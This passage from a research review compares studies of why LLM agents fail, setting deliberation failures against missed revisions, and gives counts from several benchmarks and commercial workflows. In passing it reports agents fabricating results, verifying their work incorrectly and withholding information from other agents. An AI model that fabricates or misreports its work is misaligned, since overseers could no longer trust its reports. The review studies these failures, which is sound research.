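Three of the four rarer modes match neither failure: losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and withholding information from another agent. The fourth, ignoring another agent's input, is a missed revision if the input arrived after the choice it should have changed.

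The failure mode is often a poor guide to how the run went wrong. Of the 33 runs with step repetition, 17 began with a wrong decision, so a run that looks like a clear failure to revise may well contain a deliberation failure too. Of the 44 cases of incorrect verification, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief.

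*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025) sorts errors by whether they arose in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. Planning errors are mostly deliberation failures but can include bad replanning. Reflection errors, which occur when an agent judges its results and progress, are the closest match to failures to revise. Action errors are often slips, and memory and system errors match neither failure. Half of the benchmark's 200 failed runs come from ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, so any overall frequency taken from the benchmark would depend heavily on that environment.

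Many failures in commercial settings may match neither category. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 307 failures from systems, such as travel assistants and tools for answering product questions, that people build by connecting ready-made components. The two most frequent causes were limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and badly written prompts. Only the first could be a deliberation failure, and only when the model reasoned badly rather than lacked knowledge.

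Later steps in these systems also had less opportunity to correct an error. In 68% of the failures, the problem became visible at the component that had caused it.

### How far the samples represent current agents

Most of the runs Wang and colleagues studied came from teams of GPT-4o agents answering questions, and in 92 of the 95 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system. The sample is therefore a poor guide to agents that buy tickets or change customer records, where a late revision may not undo the damage. The use of teams probably matters less for the share of wrong decisions, which would rise only from 42% to 46% if the eight faults in coordination between agents were left out.

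The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied are closer to how people use agents in late 2026, because single agents did long technical tasks using several families of newer models. Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Aghzal and colleagues chose small, cheap ones. None of the samples includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would complete many of these tasks.

Poor deliberation and missed revision may not become rarer at the same rate as models improve. If newer models make fewer bad choices early on, a larger share of the remaining failures could come from plans that were sensible at first. The balance will also depend on the work agents do. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery varied with the task and the environment's feedback, but not with the software that ran the agent.
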